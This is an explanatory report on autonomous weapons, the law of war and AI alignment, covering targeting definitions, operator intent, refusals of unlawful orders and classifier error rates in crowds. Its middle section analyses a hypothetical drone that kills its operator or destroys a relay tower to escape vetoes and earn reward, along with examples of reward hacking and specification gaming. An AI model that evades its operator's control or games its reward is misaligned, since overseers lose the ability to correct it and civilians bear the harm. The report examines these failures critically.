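# What alignment means for weapons that select and attack targets

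## Autonomous weapons and the law they must follow

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People build it, decide to use it and switch it on, but sensors and software then determine what or whom it strikes, when and where. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The crudest is the landmine, which explodes under pressure no matter who steps on it. Governments have argued for more than ten years over how to regulate the newer kinds, because better sensors and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) let these weapons search for more types of target in more places.

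AI alignment researchers usually ask whether a system does what people want without causing harm. People want a weapon to cause harm, but only within limits. Most of those limits come from the law of war, and some from commanders' orders.

### One strike, from sensor to detonation

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck at the edge of a town. The strike has five steps: find the object, identify it as an enemy radar, decide to attack it, carry out the attack and assess the result.

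With a remotely piloted drone, a crew at a ground station watches the video and identifies a truck as the target, and one of them releases the missile. Software keeps the aircraft level and may steer the missile to the spot the crew marked, but people choose which truck to attack and when. Afterwards the crew looks at the wreck and reports on the strike.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a person who makes the decision. It might combine intercepted signals with satellite images, flag the truck as a probable radar and put it near the top of a list. An officer accepts or rejects the entry, and a pilot or gun crew carries out any attack. Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, are systems of this type. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) warn in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that tools that produce so many targets encourage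 people to rely on unverified outputs. The officer's review can become cursory, but the officer still makes the decision and is responsible for it.

The same job could instead go to a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles while its sensors search. An officer sets a search area, a time limit and a "target profile", in this case the radar's characteristic signal, and launches the munition. Forty minutes later a radar inside the area starts transmitting, the signal matches the profile, and the munition dives. The officer decided to launch without knowing which radar would trigger the strike, or whether any would. Because the munition destroys itself, another sensor has to supply the assessment.

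The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines a weapon as autonomous if a match between its sensor information and a generalised profile triggers the use of force (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). Autonomous navigation does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense, and neither does "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen. A weapon can meet the definition without using AI.

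### Why the definition is in dispute

A treaty on autonomous weapons will cover whatever its definition covers, so governments and scholars fight over the wording.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, uses almost the same definition as the ICRC. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the "standard view" and argues that it is too broad because it covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars. Read literally, the paper says, the definition even covers a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) raises a related concern. It calls for separate rules for weapons that depend on modern machine learning, because these fail in ways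 that older weapons do not. It gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

A narrow definition has the opposite fault of covering too few weapons. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another narrow definition, under which an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and may also be able to change its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test a self-modifying weapon well enough for it to pass the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, so the definition would decide in favor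 of a ban before anyone had argued for one. Their objection seems right for weapons that rewrite their own rules, but Taddeo and Blanchard make that ability optional, and any computer changes its internal states as it runs.

On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of government experts adopted a report that characterises *lethal* autonomous weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, sums up the report's reception with the question "Consensus Without Agreement?" The characterisation covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, unless a human operating the system intervenes. According to a United Nations transcript of one of the last meetings, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, regardless of the purpose for which it was designed, and that the group had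 considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it. An anti-tank weapon therefore counts if it can kill. Lundgren and Wood think that this characterisation, too, covers more than it should, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people underneath.

The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Assigning a weapon a specific group can apparently take it outside the characterisation, while assigning it a class does not. For example, according to the think tank CNAS (2021), engineers designed the US Army's ATACMS missile to carry six "Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology" submunitions to ranges of 190 miles and release them over a cluster of vehicles that a human had selected. Each submunition would then search for and attack a separate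 armoured vehicle. These submunitions look like the excluded case when released over a tank column that an officer has identified, but like autonomous weapons when released over a valley that may or may not contain tanks. It is not obvious how this distinction fits with a test of pure capability, since the same hardware could do both.

From here on, this report uses "autonomous weapon" in the broad sense shared by the Pentagon and the ICRC, which covers both landmines and drones that run neural networks. These weapons share a legal difficulty that does not depend on their software: someone commits to a strike without knowing what or whom it will hit.

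### What the law requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. It applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. The most relevant rules here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Some states, including the United States and Turkey, never joined the Protocol, but its core rules are also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

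*Distinction* is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the basic duty. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a farmer who plants a roadside bomb loses protection while doing it and regains it afterwards. Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt must be presumed to be a civilian. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a house becomes one only through circumstances, for instance when troops move in, and stops being one when they leave. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include firing without aiming at a specific military objective.

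Combatants are also protected once they are out of the fight. Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

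*Proportionality* is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It appears in Articles 51 and 57. The law accepts that a lawful attack may kill civilians, and it sets no numerical limit. Because the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded before the attack from the information available. Suppose a commander bombs a bridge at three in the morning, after a week of surveillance in which nobody crossed at night, and a bus drives onto it as the bomb falls. The deaths do not by themselves make the attack disproportionate. If another commander expects to kill forty civilians to destroy one supply truck, the attack is unlawful even if the street happens to be empty. For an autonomous weapon, the judgment about proportionality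 may be made hours before the strike.

Article 57 requires attackers to take *precautions*. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. Attackers can carry out that last duty directly while they can still call the weapon back. Once they have launched a munition with no radio link, they have to meet the duty through whatever they arranged before launch.

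### Who has to comply

All of these duties fall on states, armed groups and people. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A missile, like a rifle, cannot break the law or be tried in court. A weapon "complies with IHL" only in the sense that somebody can use it lawfully, or that its software reproduces some of the results the law requires of its users. Assaad and Dorsey similarly argue that commanders who use decision-support systems cannot outsource their responsibility to technology.

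The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, the last moment at which a human can make the legal assessment, though it acknowledges that views differ on this. The user would then have to judge in advance the legality of every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC concludes that this judgement is possible only under tight constraints, and that the targets should be ones whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. It finds the use of autonomous weapons against people difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with that requirement.

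The United States has taken a more permissive position. The U.S. Department of Defense's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) state that an operator may lawfully activate such a weapon without intending to strike any specific target. Such use satisfies the requirement of distinction if the whole area of use is a military objective, or if the operator intends to attack a category of military objectives and the weapon is reliable enough to hit only those. As in the ICRC's account, the human makes the judgement before the weapon selects a target. The *Commentaries* give the example of an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles as they approach a vehicle. But an incoming rocket is about the easiest case, because it is a military object throughout its flight and cannot surrender. The example does not show how much reliability would be enough for a weapon that targets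 trucks or people.

### Orders within the law

A soldier who follows IHL still has to follow orders, and two kinds of order matter for what a weapon should do.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that set out when, where and how armed forces may or must use force. They are often more restrictive than the law and can never authorise what it forbids. An enemy warplane is a lawful target at any distance, but a government that wants to avoid a wider war might order a ship's captain to fire only at aircraft that have ignored two radio warnings and come within twenty kilometres. A captain who fires earlier has disobeyed an order but may not have broken the law of war. ROE can also change overnight, for example when a ceasefire begins, while the law stays the same.

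Commander's intent is a commander's statement of the purpose and desired end of an operation, which subordinates follow when their detailed orders no longer fit the situation. Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge so that a supply convoy can cross the river by dawn, but arrives to find the bridge destroyed. Its captain, knowing what the bridge was for, finds and secures a ford upstream without asking anyone. ROE like those in the ship example are fairly easy to translate into settings such as a distance, a time window or a list of permitted targets, but intent is not, because it is meant for situations that the person who chose the settings did not foresee.

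### Alignment and intent alignment

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Engineers can seldom specify the behaviour they want in full, so they train a system on examples or rewards, and it may learn to pursue something that only coincided with their wishes during training. An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. A system built to spare buses that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier is incompetent but may still be intent-aligned. A system that was rewarded in training for each vehicle destroyed, and that goes on attacking after its operator wants it to stop, has an alignment problem even if its aim is accurate. The word "trying" suits systems with learned goals but hardly suits a landmine, because only the person who laid it has intentions. The *alignment target*, meaning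 whatever a system's behaviour is meant to match, could be the operator's intent, the law or a moral standard, and these can conflict.

### Autonomous weapons in use

The most widely accepted autonomous weapons are defensive. Close-in weapon systems, such as the radar-guided Phalanx gun on American warships, detect incoming missiles and open fire faster than a sailor could react. Active protection systems do the same for armoured vehicles. An operator supervises and can suspend or cancel the engagement. As of October 2025, according to the ICRC, militaries generally used most autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there were no civilians or where barriers kept them out, and almost always with a person watching in real time. Mines are the main exception, and states wrote special treaties about them because they killed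 and injured so many civilians.

The munition in the radar example has a real counterpart in Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon that has flown since the late 1980s. It searches for radar emissions and dives at their source. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe its tracking functions as simple and its behaviour as predictable, which makes it a useful point of comparison. A weapon can be fully autonomous under the broad definition even if its target profile is little more than one kind of radio signal, but that signal carries no information about who is near the radar.

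Russia's Lancet, also a loitering munition, is widely used in Ukraine and reportedly includes AI-based autonomous targeting. If so, its software is picking out targets on a crowded battlefield by a much less distinctive sign than a radar beam. The evidence is weaker than for the Harpy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely on public reports up to 2024 and point out that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. The number of Lancets fired therefore does not show how many attacks were autonomous, and video of a strike will not usually show whether a person or the software chose the target. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that autonomous weapons are already in use on the battlefield. Older defensive systems have been in use for decades. Weapons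 that use machine learning to choose targets on the ground are probably in use too, but nobody outside the armed forces concerned can say how often.

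## Whose intentions a weapon should follow

Intent alignment starts from the wishes of whoever gives the instructions. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) splits it into two requirements, both of which apply fairly easily to weapons. The first, outer alignment, is that the objective engineers give a system must capture what matters, not merely something that usually accompanies it. A targeting model rewarded for finding large, warm vehicles fails this requirement, because buses are also large and warm. The second, objective robustness, is that the system must keep inferring correctly what people want when conditions differ from those in training. If every hostile vehicle in the training exercises drove towards friendly lines, a model may have learned to treat that direction of travel as a sign of an enemy, and could misidentify families who flee a battle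 in the same direction.

It is harder to say whose intent should count. An officer launches a loitering munition to carry out a commander's plan, under rules of engagement set by a government, and engineers fixed the weapon's objective, perhaps years earlier. Armed forces settle most disagreements among these people by rank. Below, "the operator" means the officer who activates the weapon on the commander's behalf.

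With a Harpy, which has no learned goal, the useful question is only whether the officer understood which signals would set it off.

This account leaves out the people with the most at stake. Neither the civilians who live beside a radar truck nor the truck's crew give the munition its orders. With most AI products, harm to outsiders is a side effect that a decent operator would want to avoid. A weapon's operator means to harm one group of outsiders and may accept harm to another. If the operator wants to kill everyone in the town, a perfectly intent-aligned weapon will help. Giving everyone's wishes equal weight would not fix this, because the truck's crew want the munition to miss. The interests of civilians and enemies have to be represented by a standard that does not depend on the operator's goodwill, such as the law or morality.

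### The law and morality as targets

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that alignment research has mostly overlooked law as a source of both answers about how AI systems should act and methods for making them comply. War looks like a promising place to start applying it, because governments have already written down rules that protect the people whom the operator's intent leaves out.

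But nearly all of IHL's rules on attacks are prohibitions or conditions. They rule out some strikes but don't determine which of the remaining strikes to make, or whether to make any. Software designed only to comply could do so by never firing. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a law-first approach to alignment and describes earlier writers' view of law as an umpire that calls foul. That view may be too limited for civilian life, but it fits the rules on attacks rather well. Someone still has to decide what the weapon is for, so in practice a weapon "aligned to the law" follows its operator's intent within legal bounds.

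A wider moral standard could fill some of the gap, and *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes two ways of building one in. The first is to try to create artificial moral agents, systems that act on the same moral standards as people. The paper rejects this as unfeasible, partly because nothing guarantees that such an agent's values would match ours. The second is for people to choose the values themselves and encode or teach them, as many researchers are now trying to do.

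People disagree about which values should apply in war. Some philosophers hold that soldiers on the unjust side have no right to kill anyone, while pacifists hold that neither side does. International humanitarian law avoids the dispute by applying the same rules to everyone. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) explains this as pragmatic, because if the rules depended on who was in the right, each side would claim to be, and compliance would suffer. A weapon built to act on its makers' view of justice would bring the dispute back. The moral standard in the cases below is therefore only the restraint that a decent soldier might show beyond what the law requires.

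### One strike, three answers

Suppose the munition circling over the edge of a town in search of an enemy radar on a truck has far better software than the Harpy's, and can recognise people on video and accept new orders in flight. If the radar transmits from an empty field and the commander wants it destroyed, the operator's intent, the law and ordinary morality all permit the strike.

Now suppose that the crew has climbed out and is walking away from the truck with raised hands. The commander, who lost friends to this battery last week, orders the munition onto the crew, and the operator relays the order. Both clearly intend the strike, but it is illegal because the crew is surrendering, and it is also immoral. A sensible reading of intent would rule out the strike if the commander were defying standing orders, since most armies' orders require lawful conduct. It would not rule out the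 strike if the government itself wanted the killing, which is the case civilians and prisoners have most reason to fear.

In a different version, the radar is transmitting, nobody else is near it, and the strike is lawful. But an hour ago the two governments opened ceasefire talks, and the commander has phoned to say there should be no strikes today. A weapon that followed only the law could still attack. Benjamin Zeskind, a US Army lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025) that this kind of intent is hard to encode because it arrives through calls, emails, meetings and formal orders, at different levels of secrecy, and may change daily even in a low-intensity conflict. A single sentence in a phone call can amount to a tactical directive. Programmers would have to capture the intent, turn it into code, test the result and retest it before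 it went out of date. Zeskind asks where a military would cut corners to keep pace. A system that could take instructions in ordinary language would shorten the process considerably, but the commander's instruction would still have to reach it.

Finally, suppose that the strike is lawful and the commander wants it. The video shows one soldier beside the truck, half dressed, washing in a bucket. Enemy soldiers remain lawful targets while they wash, but a person watching might wait until the man had walked off, or might not fire at all. The law and the operator's intent both allow the strike, and only the moral standard gives a reason to hold back. That reason may not be decisive, because the radar may guide a missile into a friendly aircraft that evening, but a person could at least weigh that risk against the soldier's life.

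### The drone that did not kill its operator

All of these cases assume that engineers can build the chosen target into the weapon. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem* (Hartridge and Walker-Munro, 2025) describes the challenge as ensuring that a weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects. The paper begins with a hypothetical from a military conference, explains objective functions and rewards, discusses testing and the weakness of apparently simple solutions, and ends with states' obligations under international law.

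In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain about a simulation in which a drone "killed" its operator. The simulation was hypothetical and had never been run, but the account became a famous news story. In Hamilton's account, the software earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to strike one. It killed the operator because these orders kept it from earning points. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's instructions.

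According to C4ISRNET's *Air Force officials musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), an Air Force spokesperson denied on 2 June that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken, but added that nobody needed to run the experiment to realise the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) adds that the thought experiment came from outside the military, though its exact origin is unclear. The story therefore doesn't show whether any real system has behaved like this, or how often it happens. It is useful as a worked example of how a stated objective can differ from the intended one.

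An objective function is a formula that defines a system's goal by assigning numbers to outcomes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that is instructed to make children smile as much as possible and surgically fixes smiles onto babies' faces. In reinforcement learning, the method that Hamilton's story implies, software tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. The total includes only what the designers scored, so it leaves out their reason for wanting missile sites destroyed, which was to keep their own side's people alive. A highly capable system can pursue a stupid goal because training improves its skill at raising the total, whether or not the total measures anything worth having.

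The penalty in the story fails because the software can escape the operator's vetoes in other ways. Suppose a sortie offers ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of the strikes. Software that obeys earns 70 points, while software that kills the operator first earns 100. If the designers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, doing so earns only 50, less than obedience. But destroying the tower still earns 100. If they penalise that as well, the drone can earn 100 by flying behind a hill where the operator's signal does not reach. In general, if obeying vetoes lowers the software's score by *V* points, any way of escaping them that loses fewer than *V* points will outscore obedience, and the designers can penalise only the ways they have thought of.

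Changing what earns points replaces one bad incentive with another. The designers could give as many points for an obeyed veto as for a destroyed site, which would remove the incentive to silence the operator. But the software could then collect points by proposing to bomb school buses, which the operator would be certain to veto. If only approved strikes earn points, training favours whatever wins approval, including showing the operator only the video frame in which a truck looks most like a radar.

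A fix outside the reward works better for this particular failure. If the missile could not physically leave the drone until it received the operator's coded "yes", the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator. Hamilton's story works only if silence counts as consent. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, points out that critics who answered the story with a call for human control had slightly missed the point, since a human could already stop the drone's attacks. That human had only a veto, though, which is weaker than a requirement of consent. However, a drone that waits for consent cannot attack while the enemy is jamming its radio, and it is no longer an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

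Another reason to doubt the story as a prediction is that software learns only from what its simulator contains. To learn this trick, it would need a simulator in which missiles could destroy the operator and the tower, and in which losing either one stopped the vetoes. A designer who built that would probably have foreseen the problem.

### Loopholes and legal assurance

Less dramatic failures are more likely, and they arise partly from the methods engineers use to make training work. Zeskind retells the case of a system that beat human testers at many Atari video games but scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get a long series of actions right before earning any points. Random attempts almost never got that far, so the software had nothing to learn from. Engineers can respond with "shaping", adding smaller rewards along the way. Rewarding survival might help in that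 game, but the software could then collect the reward by standing in a safe corner for ever.

A drone that earned points only for destroyed radars would face the same shortage early in training. Engineers might add points for detecting a radar, and the drone might then circle one radar, detecting it repeatedly. Colijn and Podar (2025), writing for the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, list several failures of this kind for autonomous weapons. In reward hacking, a system raises its measured score without achieving the goal, for instance by hitting wrecks that the damage sensor counts as new kills. In specification gaming, it exploits a gap in its rules. For example, a weapon banned from striking within 200 metres of a hospital could still ignite a fuel tanker 201 metres away. In goal misgeneralisation, a goal that suited the training exercises goes wrong in the field, as in the earlier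 example of the fleeing families. These examples are hypothetical, and the list is not a record of accidents with fielded weapons.

Hartridge and Walker-Munro connect the alignment problem to states' responsibility to respect, and ensure respect for, IHL, and to their duties under human rights law. To meet these obligations, a state needs evidence that its forces can use a weapon lawfully, and a high score in trials is weak evidence if the score may not reflect lawful behaviour. Testers have to look for situations in which the behaviour that scores well differs from what the law requires, and then judge the weapon's behaviour by the law.

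Experts disagree about how much confidence this can give. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that a military system should fail its alignment check if testers can ever provoke it into a forbidden action or recommendation. The paper also concedes that complete assurance is arguably impossible in an open-ended environment, so it resorts to thresholds. Wood is less concerned, because a drone that fired on its operator would not pass the Pentagon's review, and trials exist to find such behaviour. He worries more that public outrage at every failure will teach manufacturers to hide them. He recalls that in February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel and some communications systems as they crossed the international date line. Under enough pressure, a manufacturer that knew of such a fault might have just kept its aircraft away from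 the line. Wood seems right about what to do with failures that testers have found, but that does not help with failures that appear only in conditions nobody tried.

Wood is less convincing when he finds something promising in Hamilton's drone. Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College have proposed a "disciplined initiative" test for autonomous weapons, which concerns justified disobedience, or changing one's orders to serve a greater aim. Wood calls the drone a clear failure but thinks it showed the beginnings of this ability. Initiative is disciplined when it serves the commander's purpose, as when a captain finds a ford because the bridge is gone. The drone was inventive but not disciplined, because killing the operator served only its score.

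### Should a weapon refuse an unlawful order?

The case for letting a weapon disobey seems stronger when the order is to kill a surrendering crew. Soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, but a munition has no duties and will attack unless somebody has built in a check. A weapon "refuses" when its software blocks the strike and reports why, for example after comparing the strike with encoded rules.

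The best argument for building such a check is that, with enough obedient munitions, a handful of people could carry out a massacre. A commander who wanted one has always needed many people, any of whom might refuse.

A more ordinary argument for the check is that it would catch mistakes. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. An essay from the Dakota Digital Academy argues that a drone built on roboticist Ronald Arkin's model would not have fired on the hospital and would have warned its operator of a possible war crime, though a human could have overridden it. This is plausible only if the software had known what the building was. The US military's investigation concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building under Taliban control. A current list of protected sites might have prevented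 the attack, but software that had to identify the building from the air at night might have made the same mistake.

Galliott and Scholz make a similarly limited proposal, in which designers could program in the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites, and could stop an unauthorised user from firing at people. Galliott and Scholz do not expect machines to bear moral responsibility in the near term. On their account, the weapon carries out value-laden decisions that people built into its design. So when a rule stops the munition from diving, the people who wrote that rule months earlier are overruling the officer.

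Opponents ask who is then in command. In a 2019 guiding principle that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, governments agreed to ensure accountability for new weapons, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, notes that IHL places accountability on the commander who authorises deployment, although no single commander can answer for everything that designers and others contributed. A refusal makes accountability even harder to assign. Suppose the munition wrongly classes the radar truck as an ambulance and holds off, and the radar then guides a missile into a transport aircraft. The commander gave the right order, and the people who wrote the rule that led to the refusal were not there.

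An override would keep the commander in charge and could make responsibility clearer, since a log would record who had read the warning and proceeded anyway. But a refusal that people can override catches only mistakes, because a commander who intends a crime will override it. Without the override, the check could stop some crimes, but every misreading by the software would be final. A government that worries mostly about error will want the override, while civilians who fear that government, and who do not write the specification, would prefer a weapon without one.

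*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that a weapon which is too unpredictable may be indiscriminate, because it is hard to see how anyone could direct it at a specific military objective. This is a strong objection to a weapon that might fire unexpectedly, but an unexpected refusal hits nobody. People can still die as a result of a refusal, for example if helicopters cross the border assuming the weapon has destroyed the radar. The possibility of refusal also gives the enemy an incentive to paint red crosses on trucks, which is illegal but has happened in past wars without autonomous weapons.

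More ambitious designs do worse by this measure. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* suggests that recent advances may make it possible to train autonomous weapons to act with a moral compass under human oversight. Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the British Parliament says it is critical to the ethical debate whether any weapon can or should act as an artificial moral agent. Such a weapon's judgement might lead it to attack as well as to hold back, and a commander could foresee neither. The case for refusal is much stronger for a check that can block a strike but cannot start one, switch targets or delay an order to stop. Colijn and Podar list resistance to shutdown as a hazard, and a weapon that could overrule its operator both to attack and to hold back would make that more likely.

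### When strict compliance is too much

A one-way check against the law would spare the surrendering crew but not the man washing in a bucket. Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on people like him. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow IHL at least as well as human soldiers do, and still find a strong reason to object.

The argument starts from the fact that IHL permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. Soldiers and their superiors can therefore always choose not to attack, and some do. The best-known example, one of several collected by the philosopher Michael Walzer, is George Orwell's from the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He could lawfully have shot the man but did not fire, partly because a man in that state "isn't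 a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature.

Shany and Shereshevsky then ask what happens if weapons replace the people who have this freedom. Software that attacks whatever meets the legal test would always use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target. Each strike would be legal, but the war could become far more destructive than the drafters of the rules had in mind. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, similarly argued that people sometimes hold back from strikes that are lawful but awful, and that machines that didn't hold back would take lives that could have been spared.

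Part of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument does not depend on the number of deaths. They connect dignity to the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's view that robots lack a central component of human agency, the ability to do otherwise. While a person controls the weapon, both sides can believe that the outcome is still open, even if only a whim would save the target. Once no person controls it, they argue, neither the person who deployed it nor the target can reasonably believe that.

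The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) answers arguments from compassion by saying that anyone who counts the soldiers who spare an enemy must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that arguments from emotion must address this objection, but say that their own argument rests on choice. This reply only partly succeeds. The freedom that let Orwell lower his rifle also lets another soldier shoot a prisoner, and it is hard to see why an open outcome should be valuable in itself to the prisoner. Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh their argument, so Heller's comparison still matters, though nobody has good figures for either side of it.

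A better reply accepts Shany and Shereshevsky's account of the law but denies that autonomy leads to maximum force. Governments can set a weapon to do much less than the law allows, just as rules of engagement have always limited soldiers. The radar-hunting munition already does not attack the supply trucks and infantrymen it passes, though many are lawful targets. People decide on this restraint when they write the target profile rather than when the weapon fires. Shany and Shereshevsky allow that engineers might build weapons that hold back as people do, and that this would weaken their case, but they see few signs that states plan to, and they add that such mercy would itself be scripted.

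Restraint by category saves lives, probably more of them than battlefield mercy does. It cannot replace Orwell's decision not to shoot a man who was holding up his trousers as he ran, because nobody would have thought to write a rule for that case. How much mercy a weapon removes from war therefore depends on what it replaces. Orwell was about a hundred yards from the man. A howitzer crew firing from twenty kilometres would never have seen him, so a munition that takes over the howitzer's job removes very little mercy. A munition that replaces a drone pilot removes more, because the pilot may have been watching the man with the bucket for an hour.

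## Telling lawful targets from protected people

A weapon can spare a surrendering crew only if its software detects that the crew is surrendering. The diplomats who wrote the rule of distinction expected people to apply it by looking at a scene and judging it. To get similar results from a weapon, engineers turn that judgement into a classification problem. The software takes in sensor data and outputs a class, such as "tank" or "civilian", with a confidence score.

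In Ronald Arkin's design for an armed robot, the robot assigns each stimulus *s*, such as a figure in the video who might be a target, a pair (*p*, λ), where *p* is the perceptual class and λ is the certainty. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class, and the robot may attack *s* only if λ reaches τ. If τ for combatants is 0.9, a figure classed as ("combatant", 0.93) is eligible for attack, but one classed as ("combatant", 0.85) is not, though the robot may move closer and look again. Even an eligible target must pass a further check against encoded rules.

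Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects machines eventually to tell lawful targets from protected people better than soldiers do, partly because a robot has no need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, whereas a robot can hold fire until its certainty is high, even if it is destroyed while waiting. He also cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, perhaps partly because people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. But holding fire when in doubt helps only if the software's certainty is low when it is wrong, and neural networks often give high certainties to wrong answers when the input is unlike their training data. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

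### An accurate classifier in a crowd

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone watches 20 combatants and 980 civilians. At the chosen threshold, its classifier flags 95% of the combatants and only 2% of the civilians. Because there are so many more civilians, it flags 19 combatants and about 20 civilians, so about half of the people it flags are protected.

In general, if a share *b* of the people are combatants, and the classifier flags a share *t* of the combatants and a share *f* of the civilians, the share of flagged people who really are combatants is

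*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* = 0.02, *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, this comes to 0.49. At a trench line where half of the 1,000 people are combatants, the same classifier flags 475 combatants and 10 civilians, so 98% of its flags are right. The same problem can affect λ. If engineers calibrate the certainties on a test set with equal numbers of combatants and civilians, a flag reported as 98% certain has only about a 49% chance of being right in the crowd.

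Raising τ reduces the number of civilians flagged but also the number of combatants:

| Threshold | Combatants flagged (of 20) | Civilians flagged (of 980) | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 95% and 2%) | 19 | about 20 | about half |
| Medium (flags 70% and 0.2%) | 14 | about 2 | about one in eight |
| High (flags 40% and 0.02%) | 8 | about 0.2 | about one in forty |

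At the high setting, the drone wrongly flags one civilian for every five crowds of this size. It also fails to flag 12 of the 20 combatants, some of whom may go on to kill people. A commander whose troops are under fire will be tempted to lower τ.

These figures are for a single look, but a drone that circles for hours looks many times. At the medium setting, ten independent looks at the same crowd would flag about 19 civilians at least once. Real looks are not independent. Software that mistakes a man's broom for a rifle will probably do so again, so the true figure would be between 2 and 19. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that critics wrongly treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. Manufacturers make the same mistake if they advertise a weapon as "95% accurate" without saying how many civilians were around.

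### Objects with and without civilian lookalikes

The formula above gives much better results for some objects. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that in wars between regular armies, distinction is often a fairly simple matter of recognising objects. An anti-missile gun can treat whatever approaches its ship at missile speed as hostile, because almost nothing civilian behaves like that, so *f* is close to zero.

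Other objects have civilian lookalikes. A missile that homes in on radars may attack a civilian radar station, and an anti-tank weapon that detects the sound of heavy engines may attack an excavator or a tractor. Wood thinks commanders can manage such errors because they can predict them. A commander who knows that a weapon mistakes excavators for tanks can keep it away from building sites, or use it there only when the target is important enough to justify the risk. This seems right for tanks and radars but less convincing for ordinary vehicles. As Wood notes, both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, wounded soldiers and assault troops, so identifying a vehicle as a van, even with certainty, does not show what is inside.

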